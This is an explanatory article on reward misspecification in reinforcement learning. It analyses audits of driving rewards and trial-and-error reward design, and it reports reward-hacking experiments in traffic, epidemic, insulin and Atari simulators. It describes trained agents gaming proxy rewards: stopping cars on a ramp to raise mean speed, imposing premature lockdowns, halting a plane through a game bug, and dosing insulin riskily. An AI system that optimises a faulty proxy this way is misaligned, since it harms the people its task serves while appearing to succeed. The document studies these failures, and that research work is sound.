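| Town driving with a motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 |
| Town driving at a target speed | 1 | 599 | 25 |
| Racing game | none | 532,980 | 0 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 |

The scores depend on assumptions about speed and route length, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

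The first reward, from the paper that introduced the open driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress. On a 1 km route, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 points for distance and 3 for its gain in speed. It loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for total damage to the car. The weight on damage would have to exceed 501, about 25 million times the published figure, for the crash to score below a parked car.

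The roundabout reward shows how a designer might overlook such an error. At 5 m/s the car earns 5 points per time step, so a collision penalty of 10 looks substantial. But at ten steps per second, the car earns back the penalty in about a fifth of a second. The driving time needed to offset a collision therefore depends on the length of a time step as well as on the weights. If the designer halved the step and left the formula alone, driving would earn twice as much per second, but the collision penalty would still be 10.

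### How many crashes per kilometre

A reward can rank outcomes correctly and still weight them badly. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox gives the example of a reward that scores a crash at −50, a parked car at 0 and a safe arrival at 10. A policy that arrives safely on 90 per cent of its trips and crashes on the rest averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. This reward therefore favours that policy over staying parked, although few people would accept a 10 per cent chance of crashing on each trip.

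Knox and colleagues measure this with an indifference point, the probability of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected score. If G is the total reward for an outcome, the indifference point p satisfies

G(parked) = p · G(arrival) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

which gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

In the lecture example, p is 50/60, or about 0.83, which means five arrivals for every crash. To express the result as a distance, they calculate

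km per crash = (p / (1 − p) + 0.5) × route length

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the number of successful trips per crash, and the 0.5 accounts for the half-trip that ends in the crash.

The reward for crossing an intersection subtracts 0.01 at every step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume a 20-metre route that takes four seconds. A successful crossing then scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Crossing and waiting have equal expected reward when the probability of crossing successfully is 9.1/10.9, or 0.835. At that probability, the car crashes once for every five successful crossings, or once every 0.11 km.

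The reward for driving through a crowd was the strictest of the nine. Its indifference point is 0.962, which means 25 successful trips of 40 metres per crash, or about 1 km of driving. (The paper's appendix prints a crash score of −515.71 for this reward, but the reward formula gives the −2,342 in the table, and only that figure produces the published indifference point.)

For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States crashes per kilometre. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for drivers of that age, the highest of any age group, and multiplied it by 37 to account for drunkenness. Under even the strictest of the nine rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that drunk teenager before staying parked became the better choice.

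At that ratio, the teenager crashes about once every 2,000 km. By the same formula, the intersection reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10 to match that rate. This would still be a low standard, since drunk driving is illegal.

These figures describe what the rewards favour under perfect optimisation, not how the trained cars drove. They leave out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training, because Knox and colleagues regard it as an aid to learning rather than part of the task. One of the nine rewards is for a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues say should not be judged by real-world safety standards.

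One practical argument for low collision penalties is that an agent that drives badly and faces a heavy penalty may correctly learn not to drive at all, and then it never improves. Knox and colleagues answer that designers could start from a better policy, or begin training with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. A small penalty may well help early in training, but it still misstates the task, and a designer who leaves it in place has no reason to expect a better agent to drive safely.

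### Wrong weights or wrong features?

Wrong weights alone don't explain all seven failures. The racing reward has no term for collisions, so no change to its existing weights could make it penalise a crash. The other six rewards include some penalty that a collision triggers, and a large enough penalty would have ranked the crash below the parked car. In some of these six, other terms also distort the score.

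Under the town-driving reward with a motion planner, for example, a car that stays parked for six minutes loses about 6,000 points for failing to drive at the desired speed. A car that crashes first collects 225 points for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Raising the collision penalty from 50 to about 4,000 would reverse the ranking of the two outcomes, but the car would still earn points for distance whether or not the distance made anyone safer.

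The bonus for distance is an example of reward shaping, which means adding rewards for behaviour that the designer expects to lead to good results, usually so that the agent learns faster. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications. The designers rewarded overtaking, or penalised changing lanes, straying from the lane's centre or steering away from straight ahead. These rewards and penalties encourage behaviour that is sensible in some situations but bad in others. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

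Shaping terms differ from features that people care about for their own sake. Suppose the true reward includes both fuel costs and collisions. The fuel term discourages acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. But if both weights are right, the crash penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and any trade-off the agent makes improves the overall result. A shaping term has no right weight in that sense, and a capable agent may increase the shaping reward at the expense of everything people want. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight closely studied papers that used shaping discussed whether its own did.

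Features can also overlap. A reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills counts the damage to the car twice. Each weight may look reasonable on its own even when their combined effect is too large.

### Tuning by trial and error

Eight of the teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, watched what it did, and changed the weights or features until they were satisfied.

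This process catches obvious failures, which Knox and colleagues think may explain why they found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving literature. But it fits the reward to the agent the designers are testing. Knox and colleagues also suspect that designers train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, so it may become good enough to exploit weights that seemed harmless in the trials.

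In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners, 92 per cent of whom had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. The researchers then ran experiments in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task is to stay fed for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty.

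Every reward in the study consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Each number weights the time the agent spends in that condition, so the rewards share the same features and differ only in their weights. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 sets of weights and ranked the sets by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed a setting of the learning algorithm and ranked the sets again.

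The rankings barely agreed when the researchers changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how much the agent adjusts after each experience. Agreement was between 0.04 and 0.12, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, so how well weights worked in one setting did little to predict how well they would work in another. With one set of weights, agents spent about 94,000 steps fed over all of training when the discount factor was 0.8, but only about 12,600 when it was 0.99.

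Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with training or research experience in reinforcement learning to solve the task, choosing the reward, algorithm and settings themselves. In 53 per cent of cases, the best policy under the submitted reward failed at the task in at least one layout of the grid. The rewards were correct in 83 per cent of cases when food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. Testing only the layout with adjacent corners would therefore have missed many of the errors.

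Overfitting was common too. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm.

The rewards were wrong mainly because people rated how good each condition was and used the ratings as rewards. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though they look reasonable as a ranking of single moments. The agent stays hungry but collects 0.3 at nearly every step, while a trip to the food risks thirst and a walk back at −1 per step. Similarly, a collision penalty of 10 can look adequate to a designer who compares it with the reward for one step of driving instead of the total for a trip.

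Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. The percentages may not apply to professional work, because the study covers one task and all but one of the participants were students. But the task was far simpler than driving, and the agent could have learned it from the true reward without any tuning.

### When a means earns reward

That participant's reward function gives the agent 0.3 for not being thirsty. Thirst matters in this task only because a thirsty agent can't eat. In the earlier three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, a similar reward for the stepping stone made the worst policy look best. The smallest reward that has this effect depends on how long the agent has to wait in the common state.

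Suppose that an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step, so the average wait is 1/ε steps. If the goal is worth M and the proxy is correct except for the credit, its best policy is to stay on the stepping stone forever once the credit exceeds

εM / (1 + ε)

With a goal worth 1,000 and an average wait of 100 steps, the threshold is 9.9, or about 1 per cent of the reward for the goal. Above that threshold, the average true reward falls from 9.8 per step to −1, the lowest possible. The earlier credit of M/20 causes this drop when the average wait is longer than 19 steps.

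Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about this environment. They consider proxies that mix each state's true reward with its value, meaning the future reward a person could expect from that state. However small the share of value in the mixture, optimising the proxy leads to the worst policy if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

This is consistent with the result about Pareto optimality, because the error changes the sign of a weight. Time on the stepping stone has a true weight of −1, but its proxy weight is positive. An agent that stays there spends as much time as possible in a state that the true reward penalizes and none at the goal, so it does worse on both counts than an agent that moves on. A numeric error can therefore be as damaging as an ontological one if it leads the proxy to reward something that the true reward penalizes.

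Marklund and colleagues expect the same sensitivity in other environments that meet two conditions:

- Some states have a high reward, but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states lead towards high future rewards and the agent can visit them often, but their own rewards are well below average.

They describe a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. Earlier researchers had trained a reward function on human feedback. It rewarded the agent for reaching the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

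They also imagine an AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is an early step towards recovery, and a reward learned from therapists' transcripts might credit it. The rewards would end when a cured patient left, so the system could earn more by repeating the short exercises and never moving on to longer ones. A provider who noticed this could correct the reward, but the system might then find another intermediate step to repeat.

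## The 2022 traffic experiments

The driving audit calculated which outcomes a reward favours if an agent optimises it perfectly. Real agents optimise imperfectly, and a fault in the reward may do no harm until an agent is good enough to exploit it. Pan and colleagues tested this by writing proxy rewards with known faults and training agents of varying ability on them. They then scored each agent with a true reward that was not used in its training.

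### Training on one reward and scoring on another

Several earlier demonstrations of reward hacking used very small environments, such as a boat race on a 3-by-3 grid. Pan and colleagues wanted tasks in which a designer has to balance several goals at once, so they chose four simulators: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for a patient with Type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. Four of the nine proxy rewards are for traffic.

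The study's main variable is optimization power, Pan and colleagues' term for the range of policies that an agent can effectively search. They varied it mostly by changing the size of the agent's neural networks, which they did for all nine proxies. A larger network doesn't always make a more capable agent, so they also tried three other changes, each in one simulator: more training steps in the Atari game, finer control of acceleration in traffic, and better information about infections in the epidemic.

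A traffic agent has two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward will follow. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes an action more likely if the result was better than the critic predicted and less likely if it was worse, while keeping each change to the policy small. Pan and colleagues always made the actor and critic the same size. Depending on the simulator, their largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as their smallest.

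"The Effects of Reward Misspecification: Mapping and Mitigating Misaligned Models" plots the proxy reward and the true reward against network size. In some plots, the proxy reward rises quickly and the true reward drops quickly at a threshold size. The paper calls this a phase transition and reports that the agent's behaviour usually changes in kind at the same point.

In the earlier braking example, the best policy switched because the designer changed a weight. In this jump, the reward and its best policy stay the same, and the network's size affects whether training reaches that policy. In the earlier ramp example, suppose a small network learns only a clumsy merge, with all ten cars at 15 m/s and a mean commute of 67 seconds. A somewhat better network merges smoothly at 20 m/s and cuts the commute to 50 seconds, so both rewards improve. The next gain in mean speed, to 27 m/s, comes from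 leaving the car on the ramp, but the mean commute rises to 90 seconds.

### The simulated roads

The traffic simulator is Flow, which Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built to study roads that automated cars share with human drivers. It extends SUMO, a widely used traffic simulator, so that a reinforcement learning agent can drive some of the cars. In the settings Wu and colleagues tried, 5 to 10 per cent of the cars were automated, and the trained controllers raised the average velocity of all traffic by at least 40 per cent compared with human driving.

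The human drivers in the simulation follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from 2000. They go as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The usual form of the model is

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, and a is the driver's maximum acceleration. The gap to the car in front is s, and the driver's desired gap is s*. The desired gap grows with speed, and it grows much more if the car in front is slower.

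The formula shows why merging slows a highway down. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that a driver at 20 m/s wants to drive at 30 m/s. If the gap in front is 40 metres, the desired gap is 22 metres, and a is 1 m/s², the driver accelerates at 0.5 m/s². A car then merges into the middle of the gap at the same speed, leaving about 20 metres. The last term of the formula rises from 0.3 to 1.2, and the driver now brakes at 0.4 m/s². If the merging car enters at only 18 m/s, the desired gap rises to about 38 metres and the driver brakes at 2.9 m/s². Drivers further back may then have to brake as well.

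The agent controls only the acceleration of its own cars. For each one, it receives six numbers, which are the positions and speeds of that car and of the cars immediately in front and behind. It has no direct information about cars further away, although they also affect the reward.

Pan and colleagues used two road layouts. In the merge layout, cars from an on-ramp try to join a straight highway. In the bottleneck layout, one to four controlled cars and 10 to 20 human-driven ones pass through a stretch where four lanes narrow to two and then to one.

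| Fault in the proxy | Type | Does the true reward fall? | Is there a phase transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean velocity replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Velocity counts only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for lane changes is too small | Numeric | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for acceleration is too small | Numeric | No | No |

### Mean velocity in place of commute time

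Pan and colleagues describe the goal of the traffic task as short commutes and low acceleration, but they don't print the reward formulas. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, which uses the same merge task, lists the terms and weights:

proxy reward = 1 × velocity + 1 × acceleration + 0.1 × headway

true reward = 1 × commute time + 1 × acceleration + 0.1 × headway

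The formulas name the terms but leave out their signs. Long commutes and harsh acceleration lower the score. Headway is the distance between vehicles. The two rewards differ only in the first term, which makes this a very clean example of an ontological error.

Replacing commute time with speed still has a numeric side effect. The weight of 1 now multiplies a speed instead of a time, and no fixed weight on speed can reproduce the value of time. On a 1 km road, going from 20 to 21 m/s saves 2.4 seconds, while going from 5 to 6 m/s saves 33 seconds. An extra metre per second therefore saves about 14 times as much commute time in the slow traffic as in the fast traffic, but the proxy rewards both increases equally. Even if every car drove at the same speed, the proxy would trade time against acceleration at the wrong rate in at least one of these conditions.

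Velocity was a reasonable choice of proxy. Wu and colleagues used the average velocity of all vehicles as their measure of success, noting that it typically matters to the people who plan and operate roads. Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues (2018), in *Benchmarks for reinforcement learning in mixed-autonomy traffic*, then released four standard tasks for comparing algorithms on Flow. According to Robohub's *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, the benchmark agents trained on proxy rewards and were then graded on "the metrics that genuinely affect congestion". For the merge task, that metric was average speed, so an agent that raised it by closing the ramp would have earned a good grade.

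Average speed also works well as a proxy on some roads. On a single-lane circular track, another of the layouts in Flow, a stopped car soon stops everyone behind it, so an agent can't raise the average by sacrificing one car. It can on a ramp, because a car waiting there doesn't block other traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) explains the choice of proxy by the behaviour its designer imagines. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with better traffic, and people rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely.

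Pan and colleagues found that agents with small networks merged cars onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the controlled cars on the ramp. Mean velocity then rose because the more numerous highway cars sped up, but mean commute time also rose, as in the earlier invented example.

As network size increases, the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls, with a sharp break where the behaviour changes from merging to blocking. Pan and colleagues plot these curves and mark the transition, but they do not state the number of parameters at the break or the size of the drop.

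Laidlaw and colleagues give figures for the same kind of failure. In their version of the merge task, human-like driving had a true reward of −2,280, and an agent trained on the true reward reached −930. An agent trained on the proxy scored −57,380, about 25 times as bad as the human-like driving. That score is the median of five training runs with a standard deviation of 3,530, so the failure doesn't depend on one unlucky run. But they didn't vary the size of the network, so their result supports the 2022 curve only for large networks and doesn't test where the break occurs.

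Any such figure also depends on when the simulation stops. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that a car that never leaves the ramp has an unlimited commute time. When Pan and colleagues scored traffic policies for a later part of the study, they used runs of 270 steps, which limited how long a wait could be recorded for any car.

### Why a larger network finds the blocking policy

Pan and colleagues' general explanation is that a larger network gives the agent more policies to search, and some of the additional ones exploit the fault in the proxy. This can't fully explain the ramp result, because blocking is a simple policy. Even a very small network can stop its car by braking hard whatever it observes. (If some controlled cars are already on the highway, the network must treat them differently, but their position is among its inputs.) The small networks probably could have represented the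 blocking policy, but training didn't lead them to it.

The driver formula suggests one reason. Suppose an agent has learned to merge at the speed of the traffic and now tries arriving slightly slower. In the example above, entering at 18 m/s instead of 20 makes the driver behind brake at 2.9 m/s² instead of 0.4. Mean velocity falls, so the training algorithm makes slowing down less likely. Stopping completely would raise mean velocity, but the policies between a smooth merge and a full stop do worse than either. Training improves a policy in small steps, so the agent may stay with the smooth merge.

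To get past those worse policies, the agent has to learn that waiting a long time on the ramp increases its total reward. The benefit goes mainly to highway cars, most of which the agent can't observe, and builds up over many steps. A better critic would help because the critic predicts future reward from what the agent observes now. A larger actor could also help by distinguishing situations where braking leads to a slow merge from those where the car can stop before it reaches the highway.

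Both suggestions fit the result, but the experiment can't distinguish between them because the actor and the critic always grew together. One could enlarge only one of the two networks, or start a small network with the blocking policy and see whether it keeps that policy after further training. If it did, the small network's earlier good behaviour would have depended on where training began. Pan and colleagues report neither test.

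Blocking may also improve the acceleration term, since a stopped car doesn't accelerate and the highway cars no longer brake to let it in. If so, stopping would improve two of the proxy's three terms. The true reward has the same acceleration term, so blocking would improve that too, but the longer commute outweighs the gain.

### Velocity measured only near the merge

The scope proxy counts velocity only near the merge. As with the ontological proxy, the proxy reward jumps and the true reward drops at some network size. Pan and colleagues again show the rewards only in plots, and they don't describe what the cars did after the transition.

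Blocking the ramp would raise this proxy too, since highway cars have to slow down at the merge. But measuring only part of the road also allows another exploit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the proxy covers only the last 200 metres of a 1 km road. Traffic moving at a steady 20 m/s takes 50 seconds to cover it. If the controlled cars hold everyone to 10 m/s for the first 800 metres, the traffic might spread out and pass the merge at 30 m/s. The measured speed would then rise by half, but the whole trip would take 87 seconds, an average of 11.5 m/s. A proxy that covered the whole road would have penalised this policy.

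The scope proxy also contains an ontological error. It measures velocity over a smaller area, while the true reward for the traffic task measures commute time, so its failure can't be attributed to the restricted area alone. Isolating the effect of the restricted area would require comparing this proxy with one that measured commute time only near the merge, or using velocity over the whole road as the true reward.

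### Penalties that are too small

Two traffic proxies had the right features but gave one of them too little weight. When the penalty for lane changes was too small, larger networks again reached a point where the proxy reward rose sharply and the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues recorded neither a fall in the true reward nor a phase transition when the penalty for acceleration was too small.

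So a numeric error alone can produce a sudden failure. The earlier argument about Pareto optimality implies that an agent that optimises this reward exactly should at least gain something the designers value from the extra lane changes. But a plot of only the total true reward doesn't show whether the lane changes gained anything.

Pan and colleagues don't describe the behaviour behind the lane-change result. It presumably comes from the bottleneck, where lanes disappear and cars have to move over. They list acceleration as the agent's only control, which suggests that it affects lane changes indirectly. For example, when a controlled car slows down, the drivers behind may go round it. With a small penalty for lane changes, an agent that could direct traffic this way could gain more from faster journeys than it lost in penalties.

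The acceleration result is easier to understand, because short commutes and gentle driving often go together. Human drivers tend to produce stop-and-go waves, in which one car brakes, the next brakes harder, and the slowdown travels backwards through the traffic. The waves waste time and cause a lot of braking and accelerating. Wu and colleagues describe a field test on a circular track in which a single automated car damped the waves and cut fuel consumption by 40 per cent. An agent rewarded only for short commutes would still gain reward by preventing these waves, so it would drive fairly smoothly even if the penalty for acceleration were small.

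Lane changes and travel time are more likely to conflict, since a driver can often save time by moving to a faster lane. If this explanation is right, the harm from a wrong weight depends on whether the neglected feature conflicts with the others, which a designer could check before training. But the evidence is only one proxy that underweights acceleration and one that underweights lane changes. Pan and colleagues don't report how far they reduced either weight, so the difference could also come from a smaller cut to the acceleration weight.

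### The numbers behind the plots

The most specific figures for the traffic agents come from a collection of trained policies that Pan and colleagues assembled to test automatic detectors. They trained networks of various sizes and estimated each policy's true reward from five runs. One of the three researchers then labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous by comparing its true reward with the others', and the team dropped the ambiguous ones. For each set, they also chose a small or medium-sized network with acceptable behaviour for comparison.

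| Road and type of error | Policies kept | Problematic | Hidden layers of the acceptable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, ontological | 23 | 7 | one layer of 4 units |
| Merge, scope | 16 | 9 | two layers of 16 units |
| Merge, numeric | 10 | 7 | two layers of 96 units |
| Bottleneck, numeric | 12 | 9 | two layers of 64 units |

The proportions are weak evidence of how often each error causes harm, because the researchers chose which sizes to train. The last column gives one size at which each proxy still led to acceptable driving, but not the largest such size. For the ontological set, that network has a single hidden layer of four units. By comparison, the agents in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* follow Laidlaw and colleagues' design on the merge road, with four hidden layers of 512 units and almost 800,000 weights between those layers alone.

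The row for the numeric error on the merge road is hard to reconcile with the study's main results. The list of proxies includes only two numeric errors for traffic, so if the lane-change error belongs to the bottleneck, the merge error must be the small penalty for acceleration. Pan and colleagues recorded no fall in true reward for that proxy, yet they labelled 7 of the 10 merge policies problematic. Both could be correct, since the labels compare policies with one another, and some networks may have learned to drive badly without larger ones tending to do worse. Or the merge policies may come from a proxy missing from the main list. Until someone settles this, the finding that a small acceleration penalty is harmless deserves less confidence than the finding about the blocked ramp, which has both a description of the behaviour and later results to support it.

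### Finer control of acceleration

For the last traffic experiment, Pan and colleagues kept the network size fixed and changed how precisely the agent could control its cars. They rounded each acceleration the agent chose to the nearest multiple of ε. If ε is 1 m/s², 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1. If ε is 0.1, both stay the same. They compare finer control to being able to correct a car's course every millisecond instead of every second, but the experiment changed how precise the corrections were, not how often the agent could make them.

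As control became finer, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant and the true reward fell. (This result, too, appears only as a plot.) Every multiple of 1 is also a multiple of 0.1, so an agent with ε = 0.1 could have driven exactly like one with ε = 1 and kept the higher true reward. But other policies scored about as well on the proxy, and training produced one that was worse for the people in the cars.

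This failure would be harder for a designer to notice than the one on the ramp. When a larger network starts blocking the ramp, the proxy reward jumps, and a designer might investigate the sudden improvement. With finer control, the proxy reward stays about the same, so the designer might conclude that the extra precision had made no difference. Pan and colleagues don't describe how the driving changed, so the lower true reward could come from blocked ramps or from something milder, such as slower merging.

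## The 2022 experiments on epidemic policy, insulin and Atari

The other five proxies come from simulators of an epidemic, a diabetic patient and an arcade game. As with traffic, Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on each proxy and checked whether larger networks earned less true reward.

| Simulator | Fault in the proxy | Type | Does the true reward fall? | Is there a phase transition? |
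|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Penalty for harm to health is too small | Numeric | No | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost is missing | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Insulin | Medical risk replaces expected cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement is too small | Numeric | No | No |
| Riverraid | Surviving without shooting replaces the game score | Ontological | No | No |

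### Restrictions in a simulated epidemic

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) introduced the epidemic simulator. Its standard town has 1,000 people, who move hour by hour between homes, schools, shops and a hospital that can take 10 critical patients. The agent sets the government's level of restrictions, which runs from stage 0 to stage 4, and can raise, lower or keep it each day. It receives hospital numbers and noisy test results but not the true number of infections.

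Kompella and colleagues wrote a reward of their own for this task. With the sign reversed, the cost of one day is

0.4 × overload + 0.1 × (stage / 4)^1.5 + 0.02 × change in stage

Overload is the number of critical patients beyond the hospital's capacity, divided by that capacity. A day at the strictest stage carries a penalty of 0.1, the same as exceeding the hospital's capacity by 2.5 patients. Kompella and colleagues call their method of assigning penalties to stages arbitrary, and say that real policymakers would use the actual economic cost of each stage.

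In the 2022 study's epidemic experiments, the true reward balances health, the economy and political cost (roughly, the backlash against unpopular restrictions). When Pan and colleagues made the penalty for harm to health too small, larger networks did no worse than smaller ones on the true reward.

One possible reason is that the right policy can score far better than the alternatives. In an invented example using the 2020 formula, an unchecked outbreak fills the hospital to twice its capacity for 30 days, while 20 days at stage 2 prevent any overload. The penalty is 30 × 0.4 = 12 for doing nothing and about 0.8 for the restrictions. A designer could cut the weight on health to a quarter of its correct value and the restrictions would still score better. Doing nothing would score better only if the weight fell below about a fifteenth of its correct value.

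Leaving out political cost had a much larger effect. Larger networks imposed restrictions early, which kept hospital use low but incurred a high political cost, and the true reward fell sharply at a certain network size. Early action makes sense under this proxy. Kompella and colleagues describe the ideal response to a new disease as stopping all non-essential contact until the last infected person recovers, and note that a government has only a short time to do this cheaply. Voters may well object to a lockdown before they have seen anyone fall ill, but the proxy has no term for that.

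Pan and colleagues also increased the share of the population that the simulator tests at random, which gives the agent better information about infections. The true reward tended to fall, with no clear effect on the proxy. Better testing probably lets the agent detect outbreaks and restrict people sooner, though the published plot shows only the rewards, not the timing of restrictions. In the traffic simulation, finer control of acceleration had much the same effect on the rewards.

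Laidlaw and colleagues later trained agents with the same omission. Their base policy, which imitates a mixture of real governments' strategies and hand-written ones, had a true reward of −12.26. Training on the proxy gave a median of −29.57 over five runs, and training on the true reward gave −2.65. The runs on the proxy varied a good deal, with a standard deviation of 6.86, so the failure is clearer than its size. Their network had two layers of 128 units, the same as the one in the 2020 study, so an agent doesn't need an unusually large network to fail in this way. (The training algorithms differed, and the later agents started as copies of the base policy.)

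The 2020 reward has no term for political cost either. Its designers wanted to limit economic damage without overwhelming the hospital, and by that standard an early lockdown that works is a success. It counted as a failure in 2022 because the new true reward included political cost. An elected government has good reason to include that cost, though a public health agency might not.

### Insulin, and a reversal of roles

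The patient in the insulin simulator has Type 1 diabetes, so the body makes little or no insulin. The agent reads the patient's blood glucose and sets the insulin dose. Pan and colleagues used medical risk, a measure of the danger from glucose that is too high or too low, as the proxy reward. The true reward was the expected monetary cost of treatment, with an emergency visit for low blood sugar priced at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32.

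At these prices, one emergency visit costs as much as 4,219 units of insulin. A patient who takes 10 extra units a day uses that much in about 14 months, so the extra insulin covers its cost only if it prevents at least one visit in that time. The larger networks lowered the patient's medical risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. The true reward fell as the networks grew, without the sharp break in the epidemic experiment.

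The larger network left the patient healthier but with a bigger bill, which is hard to see as a failure from the patient's side. The study's own summary table lists the objective of the insulin task as minimising health risk, which is what the proxy measures.

Expected cost would also be dangerous to optimise. If the cost consists only of insulin and emergency visits for low blood sugar, the cheapest treatment is to give no insulin, because the patient then spends nothing on it and never has low blood sugar caused by it. But people with Type 1 diabetes die without insulin. The 2022 study used this cost only to score agents trained to reduce medical risk, and those agents had no incentive to withhold treatment.

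Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the two rewards, so that the true reward is a standard measure of the patient's health risk and the proxy prioritizes the monetary cost of insulin. The base policy, which imitates a conventional insulin controller, had a true reward of −72,600. Training on the true reward improved this to −43,400. Training on the proxy gave −599,000, about eight times as bad as the base policy, and the five runs hardly differed. The agent can cause this just by giving slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, because the patient's glucose can then end up far outside the healthy range.

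*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* keeps the swapped roles, with expected patient cost as the proxy. It notes that the simulator offers several other features related to the patient's health, and that choosing a combination of them is hard without knowing what clinicians intend.

In the 2022 experiment, an agent that spends more money to protect the patient therefore counts as misaligned, whereas in the later ones the misaligned agent is the one that saves money by putting the patient at greater risk. The researchers choose the true reward, and here their choice depends on whose interests they put first. An insurer might care most about cost and a patient about risk. Most people would presumably want a reward that gives some weight to both, and by that standard each of these "true" rewards leaves something out.

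The later version is a more convincing example of reward hacking, because few people would defend the outcome. But it can't confirm the 2022 result, since it tests the opposite error.

### Two proxies for Riverraid

In the Atari game Riverraid, the player flies a plane along a river and scores points by destroying enemies. One of the two proxy rewards gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward did not fall as the networks grew, so the summary table lists this error as harmless.

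Pan and colleagues also studied the effect of training time, using a proxy reward that underweighted the smoothness term. The true reward and the proxy both rose at first, but with further training the true reward fell while the proxy kept improving.

These results can both be correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small network's true reward peaks at 100 halfway through training and ends at 80, while a large network's peaks at 120 and ends at 85. Both agents got worse in the second half, but a plot of final true reward against network size would rise from 80 to 85, and a reader would conclude that the error did no harm. A "No" in the table means only that larger networks were no worse than smaller ones, so training on the faulty proxy may still have been unsafe.

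The two experiments may have different true rewards. The summary table describes the objective as scoring points while moving smoothly, but the discussion of training time describes it as staying alive for as many frames as possible while moving smoothly. A longer flight usually brings more points, but survival time and points are different quantities, and the study doesn't explain the change.

The other proxy rewarded what Pan and colleagues call a "pacifist run", in which the plane stays alive as long as possible and shoots as little as possible. The true reward was the ordinary game score. Proxy and true reward improved together in larger networks, even though shooting is the obvious way to score. The larger networks shot less, but they steered better, survived much longer and gained points by passing checkpoints.

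Some agents found a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level while the game keeps running. The plane stays alive without firing a shot, so the agent collects a high proxy reward, but its game score is presumably very low because the plane passes no checkpoints. This is reward hacking by the usual definition, even though the table has a "No" for this proxy too. Time alive was a fair measure of progress as long as the plane kept flying. Rewarding distance instead would have given the agent nothing for halting.

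### Counting failures by type

With the four traffic proxies, the full tally is as follows.

| Type of error | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | 1 | 1 |

A wrong or missing quantity may be more dangerous than a wrong weight, but nine cases are too few to establish this. Excluding the scope error leaves eight proxies, four of which failed. If the type of error made no difference to which proxies failed, at least three of the four failures would be ontological 17 times in 70, or about 24 per cent of the time.

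The counts also depend on what qualifies as a failure. Including falls during training would add the Riverraid movement error and bring the numeric total to two, while accepting a single exploit as enough would add the halted plane and bring the ontological total to four. Someone who takes the patient's side would exclude the insulin case. The "No" for the small acceleration penalty in traffic is doubtful, and that case could be another numeric failure.

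Pan and colleagues also did not match the errors for size. It is not obvious how large a cut in a weight would be equivalent to using speed in place of commute time. Where errors do share a common scale, their sizes differ. Leaving out political cost removes all of its weight, while setting the penalty too low removes only part of it. One would expect the larger change to do more damage, however the error is classified.

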